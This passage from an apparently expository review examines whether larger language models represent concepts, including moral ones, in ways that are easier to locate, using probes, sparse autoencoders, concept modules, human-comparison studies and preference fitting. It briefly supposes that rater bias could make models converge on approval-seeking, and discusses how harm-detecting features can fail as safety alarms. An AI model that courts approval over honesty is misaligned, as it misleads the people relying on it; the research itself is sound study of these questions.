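They also found that dedicated neurons matter less in larger models. Setting the French neuron to zero raised the prediction error on French text by 8 per cent in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2 per cent in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The larger model has about 524,000 neurons, compared with 12,000 in the smaller one, and many others evidently contribute to its handling of French. Disabling a neuron may therefore fail to remove a concept from a model, even if the neuron's activity is an excellent indicator of that concept.

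None of their features concerned morality, and 6.9 billion parameters is small by current standards. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) studies "Rosetta neurons", which recur across separately trained models, in models of up to about 30 billion parameters. It argues that these neurons become increasingly selective relative to other neurons as models grow. This would be consistent with some neurons specialising while most don't. However, the study measures selectivity in language models by how unevenly a neuron's effect is spread across the vocabulary, so a selective neuron may just promote a few words.

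Findings about particular neurons also transfer poorly from one model to another. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) retested several such findings on 17 models. Deleting the neurons most important for Chinese hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models, and with one method of choosing the neurons, this held in models of up to 72 billion parameters. But most of the study's other main results depended on the model's size, its family or how the researchers selected the neurons.

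### Searching without labels

Probes require someone to name the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without needing labels, by learning a long dictionary of directions. The encoder scores every entry against a list of activations, keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining entry by its score and adds up the results. Training adjusts the encoder and the entries to bring this sum as close as possible to the activations. People then read the texts that activate an entry and try to work out what it represents.

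Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on GPT-4's activations in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). When they ran GPT-4 on the reconstructed activations, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute, so even 16 million entries missed a good deal of what GPT-4 was using. Among models with the same design, larger ones needed more entries to reach a given reconstruction error, and adding entries reduced their error more slowly.

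Larger dictionaries recover more of the concepts people already have in mind. Gao and colleagues looked for the single entry that did best on each of 61 labelled tasks, such as judging sentiment or identifying a language. The best entries generally improved as the dictionary grew, and they did better than single activations.

But a larger dictionary may also divide a concept into pieces, which researchers call feature splitting. A small dictionary might contain one entry for threats, while a larger one might have entries for threats in ransom notes, in legal letters and between children, but none for threats in general. A related failure is absorption, where a general entry does not activate on the cases that a more specific entry covers. A safety team that used the "threat" entry as an alarm would miss those cases. Neither failure necessarily raises the reconstruction error, so a good score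 on this usual training measure does not rule them out.

Good scores on other tests can mislead too. Shi and colleagues describe autoencoders that scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, even though researchers had constrained the autoencoders' directions to stay close to their random starting points. An entry that looks meaningful is therefore weak evidence that the model has a matching concept.

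Scale may make it easier to find a value we can name but harder to discover one we haven't thought of. A probe trained on labeled examples can combine any number of pieces of a concept, and Wu and Wei found that probes usually need fewer labels on larger models. Someone without labels has to search a dictionary that gets longer as the model grows, and do more work to decide which entries belong together.

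### Concepts that lie on curves

Some of the splitting may occur because the concept isn't a single direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences that differed mainly in one attribute, such as an age, a temperature, a weekday or a colour, and ran PCA on the activations. The points formed smooth curves and surfaces, with similar values close together. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it. When the researchers gradually moved the activations from the centre of the "Wednesday" points to the centre of the "Thursday" points, the model's answers changed smoothly, so it uses at least some of this structure.

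A linear probe can still work on a curve. When temperatures lie on an arc, a probe that points towards the middle can give lukewarm water the highest score. This would be impossible on a straight line, where the highest score is always at one end. However, each temperature on the arc needs a different probe direction, so no single direction represents temperature. If a model placed the severity of harm on a curve that bent back on itself, a probe trained only on trivial and terrible harms could rank moderate ones wrongly. This possibility still needs testing, because the concepts that Bhalla and colleagues describe are not moral ones.

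Sparse autoencoders have more trouble with curves. Ideally, a few entries would span the flat space containing the curve, and the same few would respond to every point on it. Bhalla and colleagues found that, on artificial data with known curves in 128 dimensions, this worked best when about four entries could be active at once. With fewer, the autoencoder divided each curve among unrelated groups of entries, while with many more, redundant entries responded to every point and none was specific. In Llama, they found a fragmented mixture in which most entries responded to a short stretch of a curve.

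This explains several disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. Two training runs can cut the same curve into different pieces, so their dictionaries differ even though both reconstruct the curve well. Steering along one entry can fail because it pushes the activations off the curve. Bhalla and colleagues could recover whole curves afterwards by grouping entries by whether they tended to activate together or exclude each other, though entries with mixed roles made this unreliable.

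Curves also make it harder to interpret the growing dictionaries, because extra entries may represent new concepts or just finer pieces of common curves. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows that under some conditions a large number of entries could go to common curves, but it doesn't establish whether real models meet those conditions. When the toy features also varied in strength, adding entries soon stopped helping, so this may not happen in practice.

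In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) grouped tokens whose activations lay close together and treated each dense region as a concept, without assuming that concepts correspond to directions. This revealed differences between layers that a standard linear comparison had blurred. Models of different sizes in the Qwen3 family grouped tokens in similar ways, but models from different families matched only weakly. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had finer structure in its middle layers than the 8-billion-parameter one.

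The finer structure hints that size adds detail, but the method leaves many tokens out. It placed only about 45 per cent of tokens in any group in a typical layer, and that share fell from roughly 65 per cent in early layers to 40 per cent in late ones. Many of the groups were also about grammar. Another language model labelled 53 per cent of the groups found in Qwen3-8B as purely syntactic.

### Little sign of a steady trend

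If concepts became steadily more separate inside models as the models grew, comparing several sizes in one family should show it. Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026) made this comparison in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, using concepts unrelated to morality. They wrote documents that switched between English and German every three sentences and between two topics every four. A model reading them can track how many sentences have passed since each kind of switch. In ten models, probes could read both counts from the same activations.

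Each count had its own plane in activation space, and the planes overlapped. The smaller angle between them averaged 54 degrees, compared with 80 for unrelated planes. But deleting the language plane and retraining the probe removed 84 per cent of the above-chance accuracy for the language count and only 3 per cent for the topic count. Researchers may therefore be able to separate concepts even when they overlap, as care and fairness do.

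The planes did not become steadily easier to locate as models grew. In five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, Zhang and Marin-Llobet estimated the language plane from separate halves of the documents. The two estimates differed by 17 to 27 degrees, with no steady trend. The two counts were also about equally independent of each other at every size. Harm or fairness could still show a trend, because even the smallest model could count sentences between switches and may have had little left to learn.

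*Beyond Language* (2026) compared the activations of texts that express the same idea in different formats, such as prose and mathematical notation. The correlation between sharing an idea and having similar activations was highest in the middle layers, and rose from 0.10 to 0.20 with model size. The correlation for sharing a format was between 0.43 and 0.53. Ideas may therefore become more prominent as models grow without becoming the main factor in how models arrange text. This would help explain why Freire and colleagues' 300 components reliably improved with size but their single principal component did not.

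Wider models don't always spread information across more dimensions. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) measured the effective number of dimensions in what the paper calls the discriminative subspace of the activations. Across ten assistant models, the average was about 4, with no clear relation to width.

Depth can matter more than any of these differences in size. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) studied a model whose feed-forward units each combine two named conditions. The researchers deleted the units' output in one layer, then restored it a few directions at a time. Recovering 95 per cent of the lost performance took four directions in the first layer and about 256 in layers 9 and 10. The early layers repeated a few operations many times, while the late layers' operations were more spread out. If a comparison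 of model sizes doesn't match layers by depth, it can make concepts seem either more concentrated or more spread out as models grow.

### Spreading moral concepts over experts

Some models, called mixture-of-experts models, can grow by adding experts. These are small feed-forward blocks that replace the single large block in each layer, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Ai2's OLMoE has 64 experts per layer and picks eight, so it uses only 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters for any one token. If a few experts specialised in morality, developers would have an obvious place to monitor or edit.

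Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Output Dilution*, found no experts that specialised in moral content. He trained a separate probe on each of the 1,024 experts in OLMoE, using the same 240 pairs of moral and neutral sentences as in his study of training checkpoints. All but four of the probes were more than 75 per cent accurate, and in the best layer every one exceeded 84 per cent. The router's probability of choosing any given expert differed by at most 1.8 percentage points between moral and neutral sentences. He also found no specialists at any of the 11 training checkpoints he tested, and the five best experts changed almost at random from one checkpoint to the next.

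He summarises the evenness with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all values are equal. It never exceeded 0.023 in the final model. This is weaker evidence of evenness than it seems, because accuracies between 50 and 100 per cent can't be very unequal. If five of the 64 experts in a layer had 100 per cent accuracy and the rest had 50 per cent, the coefficient would still be only 0.07.

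A more serious problem with the test is that the experts' inputs already contained moral information from earlier layers. Reblitz-Richardson gave every expert the same activations, including those the router would have sent elsewhere, so an expert that merely passed the information on would score well. The probes show that moral information is available in every expert's output, but not that every expert helps compute it. Probing experts given random weights would show how much of the accuracy comes from the input alone.

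*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) used sparse probes like those of Gurnee and colleagues to study neurons inside experts. It found that a single neuron often detected a concept almost perfectly, whereas the dense models it compared, which have no experts, needed several. A concept could still be spread across experts, since every expert could carry it in one neuron. The single-neuron finding has not been tested on Reblitz-Richardson's moral sentences.

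Moral probes on OLMoE were also more fragile: they matched the accuracy of those on the dense OLMo-2 1B, at 99 per cent in the best layer, but failed at less than a quarter of the noise. Reblitz-Richardson attributes this to OLMoE's feed-forward output, which is on average 74 times smaller. As with his other measurements of fragility, much of the gap comes from adding the same amount of noise to activations of different sizes. In his later study of the six moral foundations, OLMoE was about 2.3 times as fragile before he corrected for size and about 1.2 times as fragile afterwards. Using experts therefore seems to have made little difference to how robust the moral concepts are relative to the rest of the activations.

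### Building the concepts in

Developers could decide before training where a model must put its concepts, instead of searching for them afterward. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Guide Labs did this with Steerling-8B. The company built a library of more than 33,000 concepts from tags on millions of documents and used it to label over a trillion tokens of training text. It then inserted a concept module between the model's last layer and its output.

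The module replaces the final activations h with a sum of three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is the sum of the named concepts' learned vectors, each weighted by how strongly the module detects that concept. The second, û, is the same kind of sum for about 100,000 unnamed concepts that the model learns on its own. The third, ε, is the remainder. Because the output step is linear, the score of each possible next token is exactly the sum of the contributions from individual concepts and the remainder. Developers can also steer the model by adding a concept's vector to the model's activations, without first estimating the direction.

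Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary models and models with the module over a thousandfold range of compute. The module only slightly changed how fast prediction error fell as compute increased, and they found no sign of a penalty that grows with scale. The module accounts for 89 per cent of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model and 4 per cent in an 8-billion-parameter model, and would account for less than 1 per cent in the largest current models. Steerling-8B scored within about 10 per cent of similar-sized open models on average, although those models had used 2 to 16 times as much compute.

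Four measures of interpretability improved as compute increased. The table compares the values Madsen and colleagues extrapolated from small models with the values they measured in Steerling-8B.

| Measure | What it tests | Predicted | Measured | Improves mainly with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | Whether the module detects the labelled concepts | 0.002 | 0.002 | Parameters |
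| Independence loss (lower is better) | Whether named and unnamed concepts carry different information | 2.16 | 1.55 | Parameters |
| Concept contribution (at most 1) | How much of the output comes from concepts and not the remainder | 0.92 | 0.88 | Both |
| Concept alignment (1 to 5) | Whether a concept's vector favours related words | 3.87 | 3.77 | Training tokens |

This is the clearest evidence so far that concepts can become easier to locate as models grow, but some of the measures are weaker than they look. The concept loss of 0.002 is low partly because nearly all of the 33,000 concepts are absent from any given passage. If a passage contained ten of them, a module that ignored the text and gave every concept the same low probability would score about 0.003. The contribution measure counts unnamed concepts as well as named ones, so a score of 0.88 doesn't mean that people can understand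 88 per cent of the output. Compute explained only 49 to 75 per cent of the variation between models, and the smallest models may have done badly partly because the module left so little room for anything else.

Madsen and colleagues' claim that the module "sidesteps superposition by construction" is only partly right. A model of this size has a few thousand activations per layer, so 33,000 concept vectors must overlap. But developers know each vector and can see how strongly the module activates it. The module is at the end of the model, and the layers before it can still combine concepts in ways that nobody has labelled.

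The measures didn't improve steadily during Steerling-8B's own training. In the last third, the independence loss rose sharply as named and unnamed concepts began to carry overlapping information, and a late checkpoint could not be steered reliably. Madsen and colleagues blame the overlap on training schedules that hid too much of the text while relying less on the correct concept labels. The overlap had not appeared in their tests on smaller models. They attribute the unreliable steering to the absence of steering during training.

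## Whether larger models' concepts move towards human ones or away

A probe for harm finds whatever in the model best matches people's labels, which isn't always the concept people have. A larger model could separate harmful from harmless requests more sharply and still classify unlabelled cases differently than people would. Hollowell measured closeness to human ratings directly from the activations of three Gemma 2 models and found almost no change with size. Other researchers have looked for a trend in four ways.

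| Measure | What researchers compare | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a feature | Whether people who have seen examples can tell what else a feature responds to | People may understand a feature that plays no part in their own thinking |
| Similarity judgements | Whether people and models group the same things together | A model may group things as people do for different reasons |
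| Brain activity and reading times | Whether activations predict how people respond to a text | The prediction may rest on simple properties such as sentence length |
| Moral judgements | Whether people and models give the same answers | Answers also depend on assistant training |

### Can people tell what a feature responds to?

Most of this research uses image models, because people can check a feature by looking at pictures. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) chose 84 units at random from each of nine models. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that barely activated it, then picked which of two new images activated it more. When the examples were photographs, participants were right about 80 per cent of the time for every model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.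 No newer model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), the 2014 classifier that was Hubinger's example of a readable network. The largest model had only 89 million parameters. The training sets varied more in size, from about 1 million to 400 million images, but this made no difference to interpretability either.

The test had a flaw in that people could rule out a new image because it looked like the weakly activating examples. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on two of the models, replacing the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the range, which carry almost no information about the unit. People should have been guessing, yet they were right 60 per cent of the time on one model and 54 per cent on the other. When the models' scores are measured from these baselines, the two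 swap places in the ranking.

Colin and colleagues therefore designed a test with no wrong answer to eliminate. They compared six vision transformers. Two were supervised, meaning that they had learned to name the objects in labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, trained for general use without such labels. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with captions. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each model, then selected the three features that mattered most to classifying each of 559 images.

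Participants studied nine images that activated a feature, with heat maps showing where it responded, and an artificial image made to activate it. Some then clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. Others described the feature in a few words. The researchers used separate models to measure how well each description fitted the images and how similar different people's descriptions were. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

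| Model | Training | Click score (chance is 50) | Description fits the images (chance is 0.19) | Match between descriptions | Confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Supervised, smaller | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
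| SigLIP | Images and captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below the supervised model of the same size on all three measures of understanding. People were most confident about DINOv2, although it scored lowest on two of the three. Someone reading through a dictionary of features may therefore feel sure what each entry represents and still be wrong.

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between a model's interpretability and its performance at classifying images, dividing them into regions or telling objects apart, and they call interpretability and performance "orthogonal". But they compared only six models, so a correlation had to be stronger than about 0.81 to count as significant. The correlations for classifying images and dividing them into regions ran from −0.48 to −0.77, so more capable models may well be somewhat harder to interpret,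 but the study is too small to tell.

The study suggests that foundation models may owe some of their success to "superhuman" features, which help with the task but make little sense to people. This is possible, but a simpler explanation is that the less interpretable models have more diffuse features. Their features tended to respond across wide areas of an image, and the concentration of a model's features had a 0.91 correlation with its click score. A diffuse feature is hard to point at even if it represents something ordinary, such as an outdoor scene. DINOv3, whose training encouraged local features, was far easier to interpret than DINOv2 and was one of the most capable models in the study.

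The study also provides little evidence about the effect of size, because it mainly compares training methods and five of its six models are the same size. In the one comparison between sizes, the larger supervised model scored higher on clicks and on the match between descriptions. In an equivalent test for values, people would see sentences that activate a harm feature and then predict which new sentences will activate it. The test would be repeated with language models of several sizes.

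### Which things belong together?

In Colin and colleagues' study, people also found features easier to interpret in models that grouped objects broadly as people do. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) measured such grouping in 77 open language models with 100 million to 42 billion parameters. The researchers asked each model 35,000 questions about 128 everyday objects, in the form "which is most similar to a lion: a banjo or a car?" An algorithm then placed the objects as points in 30 dimensions so that those the model had judged similar lay close together.

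They had a human map of the same objects, which other researchers had built from 4.7 million judgements. They rotated, shifted and rescaled each model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible, then computed

R² = 1 − (squared distances that remain after fitting) / (total variation in the human map)

A score of 1 would mean the model reproduced the human map exactly. Assistants scored higher than base models, while parameter count had a limited effect. Studdiford and colleagues repeated the analysis on 213 emotion words, which are closer to values than words for objects such as banjos.

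This is weaker evidence against an effect of size than it sounds. Two of the four strongest predictors in the statistical model were the width of the activations and the width of the feed-forward step, and both grow as models get larger. If these already account for the benefit of size, parameter count will add little. Some earlier studies using the same kind of question found that larger models were closer to people. The advantage of assistants is also hard to interpret, because the test relies on a model's answers and a base model may just be worse at answering questions.

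In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026), twenty people and five language models rated 766 Mandarin words on ten qualities, including movement, time, emotion and how social a word is. The researchers also recorded brain activity from one person telling eight stories and from 22 people listening to the recordings, and tested how well the ratings explained the match between the speaker's brain activity and the listeners'. Larger models came closer to people on both the ratings and the brain data. The widest gaps were in animacy (whether something is alive), emotion and socialness.

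Of the ten qualities, those three have most to do with morality, because judging a harm requires knowing who can be hurt, how it feels and how the people involved are related. But the finding doesn't mean that the gaps grow with size, and the evidence for any trend is weak. Four of the five models are from OpenAI, which doesn't publish their sizes, so the "larger" models may be closer to people because they are newer rather than larger.

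### Brain activity and reading times

Several studies have reported that larger language models predict people's brain activity and reading times better, which would suggest that they process language more as people do. Researchers usually fit a linear regression that predicts a measurement, such as how long readers spend on a word, from a weighted sum of the model's activations at that word. They then correlate its predictions with measurements that were not used to fit it. As with probes, a wider model may do better only because it gives the regression more activations to use.

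In *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025) tested this with untrained copies of language models, using three sets of reading times and two sets of brain scans. They first reproduced the familiar result with 25 trained models of up to 66 billion parameters, finding that larger models predicted the human data significantly better on three of the five datasets.

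They then compared trained and untrained versions of the Pythia models at four depths. The untrained versions *also* predicted better as they grew, on four of the five datasets at every depth. An untrained network knows nothing about language, but it mixes the words of a text in many random ways, and some of those mixtures happen to follow simple patterns in the human data, such as where a word stands in its sentence. To isolate what training adds, Lin and colleagues subtracted one correlation from the other:

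contribution of training = r(trained model) − r(untrained model)

This contribution shrank with model size in all 20 combinations of dataset and depth, significantly in 14. On three of the five datasets, it reached zero at a few billion parameters.

On most datasets, the larger trained models predicted the human data better than the smaller ones did, but their lead over untrained copies shrank. The paper's full title can therefore mislead, because it says that larger models predict the data "more poorly" once width is controlled for. A difference between correlations can also shrink when training contributes just as much as before, because correlations from separate sources don't add. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with R², where independent contributions do add, and found the same pattern. They also checked whether the larger models had reached the limit that noise in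 the data places on any prediction. Nearly all the scores were below that limit on the two datasets where they could estimate it.

So most of the apparent trend towards human language processing comes from width. This should make us more cautious about the fall in Wu and Wei's probe error, but the result doesn't apply to it directly. Untrained models predict reading times fairly well, but when Bao and colleagues probed an untrained Llama model for truth, they found almost nothing. How long someone looks at a word also depends a good deal on its position and predictability, and hardly at all on the reader's views about fairness.

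A model can also become less like a human reader by getting better at predicting text. Earlier studies used how improbable a model rated each word to predict people's reading times, and found that the predictions got worse beyond a certain model size. A model trained on far more text than any person has read will predict words that no reader would expect, but its concept of cruelty could still be an ordinary one.

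### Two studies of moral judgement

Two recent studies that compare language models directly with people on moral questions seem to reach opposite conclusions. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* found that larger models are closer to human preferences, while *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) found that they are further away.

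The first study uses the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The scenarios vary nine factors, such as the characters' age and number, whether they are human, and whether they are crossing legally. For each factor, the study measures how much it changes the choice. If a model spares the young in 70 per cent of cases and the elderly in 30 per cent, its preference for the young is 0.4. The nine preferences form a list m, and the distance between the model and the human average h is

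D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

This distance shrank with model size roughly as N^(−0.10), so a model ten times larger was about 21 per cent closer to people. Halving the distance requires a roughly 1,000-fold increase in size, which spans most of the range tested. Size explained only half of the variation between models, and models that reason at length before answering were closer to people than expected for their size.

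Some of the trend may come from larger models answering more reliably. A model that chose at random would score zero on all nine preferences, so its distance from people would equal the human preferences' distance from zero. As models get better at following the scenarios, their preferences move away from zero, and any tendency in the human direction reduces the distance. The small models in the study varied a great deal, as we would expect if some were answering partly at random.

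Kirgis asked 21 models to rate how wrong the act was in each of 116 short scenes, on a scale from 0 to 4. The scenes came from a published survey based on moral foundations theory. In one, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Compared with a nationally representative sample of Americans, the models on average rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious, with the largest gap on loyalty. In a plot of the ratings' first two principal components, the larger and newer models from almost every company lay further from the human average.

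| | Moral Machine study | Kirgis |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 75 versions, 0.27 billion to a trillion parameters | 21 models from six companies |
| Questions | Up to 10,000 crash dilemmas | 116 everyday scenes |
| What the answers measure | Weight given to nine factors in a forced choice | How wrong an act seems |
| Human comparison | Average of 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories | One survey of Americans |
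| Evidence for the trend | A power law fitted to model size | Positions on a two-dimensional plot |

The two results are compatible. Nothing in the Moral Machine involves loyalty or sanctity, so a model could move towards the human average on whom to spare in a crash while giving less and less weight to betrayal. The studies also use different human averages. Kirgis tested only models that were already competent, whereas the Moral Machine study includes many small ones, which had more room to move towards the human average by answering consistently. The Moral Machine trend continues up to a trillion parameters with no sign of a reversal, which counts against combining the two results into a rise and fall like Olah's curve.

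The Moral Machine study gives better evidence about size than Kirgis's study does. Kirgis didn't fit a trend to parameter counts, which most of the companies keep secret, and a plot of two components can misrepresent distances in the full set of ratings. The largest models in his sample with published sizes, from DeepSeek and Meta, were in the group closer to the human average. Which company trained a model seems to matter more than its size. Kirgis suggests that the gap on loyalty may arise because companies deliberately train their assistants to be honest, and honesty often conflicts with loyalty. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites an earlier study that found larger models closer to people's moral and political values, so the direction is not settled even within this field.

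Both studies tested mainly or only models with later training, and both measured answers rather than activations. A model could accurately represent how wrong Americans think disloyalty is and still give a lower rating of its own when asked. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) also suggests that answers are a poor guide. When models explained their moral choices, they mostly appealed to universal rights and principles, whereas most adults appeal to law and social order. Some models gave these explanations for choices that reflected much less principled reasoning. To separate the effects of size and later training, researchers could give both the crash dilemmas and the everyday scenes to base models of several sizes from one family, and probe their activations for the human ratings.

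### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Other researchers compare models with one another. If different models end up with the same concepts, those concepts may reflect the world, as Wentworth's natural abstractions would. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things, with images and text here being shadows of the same events.

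Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence as models grow. Models trained on more tasks have fewer options, because fewer representations are good enough for all of those tasks. Larger models are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, and they expect this tendency to be stronger in larger models.

They also prove convergence in an idealised world. Suppose a model learns to tell whether two events a and b occurred close together in time. Under certain conditions, the best such model gives them activations whose product (multiplying matching entries and adding up) equals, up to a constant,

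log [P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur together. If they coincide four times as often as chance would predict, this is log 4, or about 1.4. The formula depends only on which events go together, so a model that sees pictures of the events and one that reads about them learn the same similarities. But the proof requires every event to have exactly one picture and one description, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that this fails for abstract ideas. Their example is "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write and hard to photograph. Fairness has the same problem.

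To measure convergence in real models, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented as most similar. They then found the ten captions that a language model represented as most similar to the picture's own caption, and counted how many items appeared in both sets. For a photograph of a beach, if the vision model's ten include a harbour and a desert while the language model's include a harbour and a fishing boat, only the harbour counts. The share of matches rose as language models got better at predicting text, but it reached only 0.16, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and chance is about 0.01. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or real disagreement.

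### Does the convergence hold up?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that size alone can inflate some measures of similarity. One is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which works roughly like a correlation between two models' complete tables of similarities. With a fixed number of examples, CKA between two unrelated models rises with their width. Deeper models also get higher scores because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so more layers give more chances of a high score.

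Their correction is to shuffle the pairs, so that each picture goes with a random caption, and repeat the whole search many times. If τ is a score that only 5 per cent of the shuffled runs exceed, the corrected score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if this is negative

When τ is 0.20, the correction lowers a raw score of 0.30 to 0.125. After correction, the correlation between CKA and language model quality fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close together but not on the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

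Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the neighbours match in any detail. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest are the closest 1 per cent, so a sports car may count as a neighbour of a bus because the collection has nothing more similar. When they increased the collection to 15 million, the share of neighbours that matched between one vision model and one language model fell from 13.5 to 0.8 per cent. Pairs of models of the same kind still shared 35 to 62 per cent of their neighbours in the larger collections. Vision and language models apparently agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but this trend levelled off among recent models when they measured quality by tests of reasoning and knowledge.

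Some of the dispute is about the measures. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) distinguishes the relations between items from the distances between them, and finds that the relations converge both locally and across the whole collection. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the measure used for the whole collection mostly repeats information about each item's nearest neighbour. They also show that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a real trend, because picking the best layers raises the chance level more in some models than in others. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend in CKA with language-model size kept its direction after correction. Whether the overall arrangement converges is therefore still an open question, while convergence in broad categories is fairly well supported.

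Broad agreement may be enough for some purposes. A harm probe mostly has to separate violence from harmless topics such as gardening, which requires only a coarse arrangement of concepts. Deciding whether a white lie is closer to politeness or to fraud depends on fine detail, where vision and language models differ most.

### Models can converge without converging on us

None of these comparisons between models includes humans. Language models agree closely with one another. When Koepke and colleagues gave six of them captions for pictures of similar things, such as one kind of animal, the models' rankings of which captions were most alike correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. But these models learned from much the same text with much the same methods, so they could agree this closely whether or not their concepts match ours.

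Some of the agreement may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found an average CKA similarity of 0.612 between trained models, but 0.864 between models with random weights. A shared architecture can make activations similar before the models have learned anything, and training then makes them less similar. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, argues that similarity between two representations doesn't establish what either is about.

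One way to compare models with people is to compare their representations with those in human brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if models are converging on a representation that brains share, then whatever drives the convergence, including size, should also bring models closer to brains. Lin and colleagues' results count against this, at least for reading and listening to stories. Huh and colleagues raise the concern that AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning. Models might then become more human-like because their designers prefer it, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

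For values, the near-miss objection is the bigger worry. If every company hires raters with the same weakness for flattery, all their models may converge on a concept of approval, and a probe for that concept would work on all of them. A better test would be to ask people and models of several sizes which of two acts is more like a third, using acts that are harmful but approved of, or harmless but disapproved of. One question could be whether reporting a friend's fraud is more like betraying a friend or more like returning a lost wallet.

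## Whether the concept found is the one the model acts on

A model can represent a person's values without acting on them. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.3-70B that it was a particular American politician and had it choose between pairs of outcomes. Its preferences as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its preferences as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only at 0.13 with its preferences as Donald Trump. Because one model can work out several conflicting sets of values, finding one of them in its activations doesn't show that this set guides the model when nobody assigns it a role.

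Wentworth treated this as a separate step in his argument and thought it much less likely to succeed than the step about concepts. Scale could help if larger models tend to act on the values they represent. Researchers need a way to measure what a model prefers before they can test that.

### Fitting a utility to forced choices

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed these outcomes in pairs to 23 assistant models, which had to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they presented the outcomes in both orders because models are often biased towards one letter.

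If a model chooses consistently, its choices should fit a single scale, called a utility, with better outcomes higher up. Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of an outcome x varies from one choice to the next around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The probability that the model picks x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the fall in poverty has an average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and the kayak has an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.8. (These values are invented.) The square root is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the model should choose the fall in poverty with probability Φ(1.2), or 88 per cent. If both standard deviations were twice as large, the figure would be Φ(0.6), or 73 per cent.

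With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, so Mazeika and colleagues asked models about a sample and tested the fitted utilities on pairs they had left out. The fit improved as models became more capable. Circular preferences, such as x over y, y over z and z over x, occurred in less than 1 per cent of cases in the largest models, compared with 25 per cent for random choices. More capable models also valued gambles more consistently. For example, the value they gave a 50 per cent chance of $100 was about the average of the values they gave $100 and nothing. Most of these comparisons measure capability by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, so they are only indirect evidence about parameter count.

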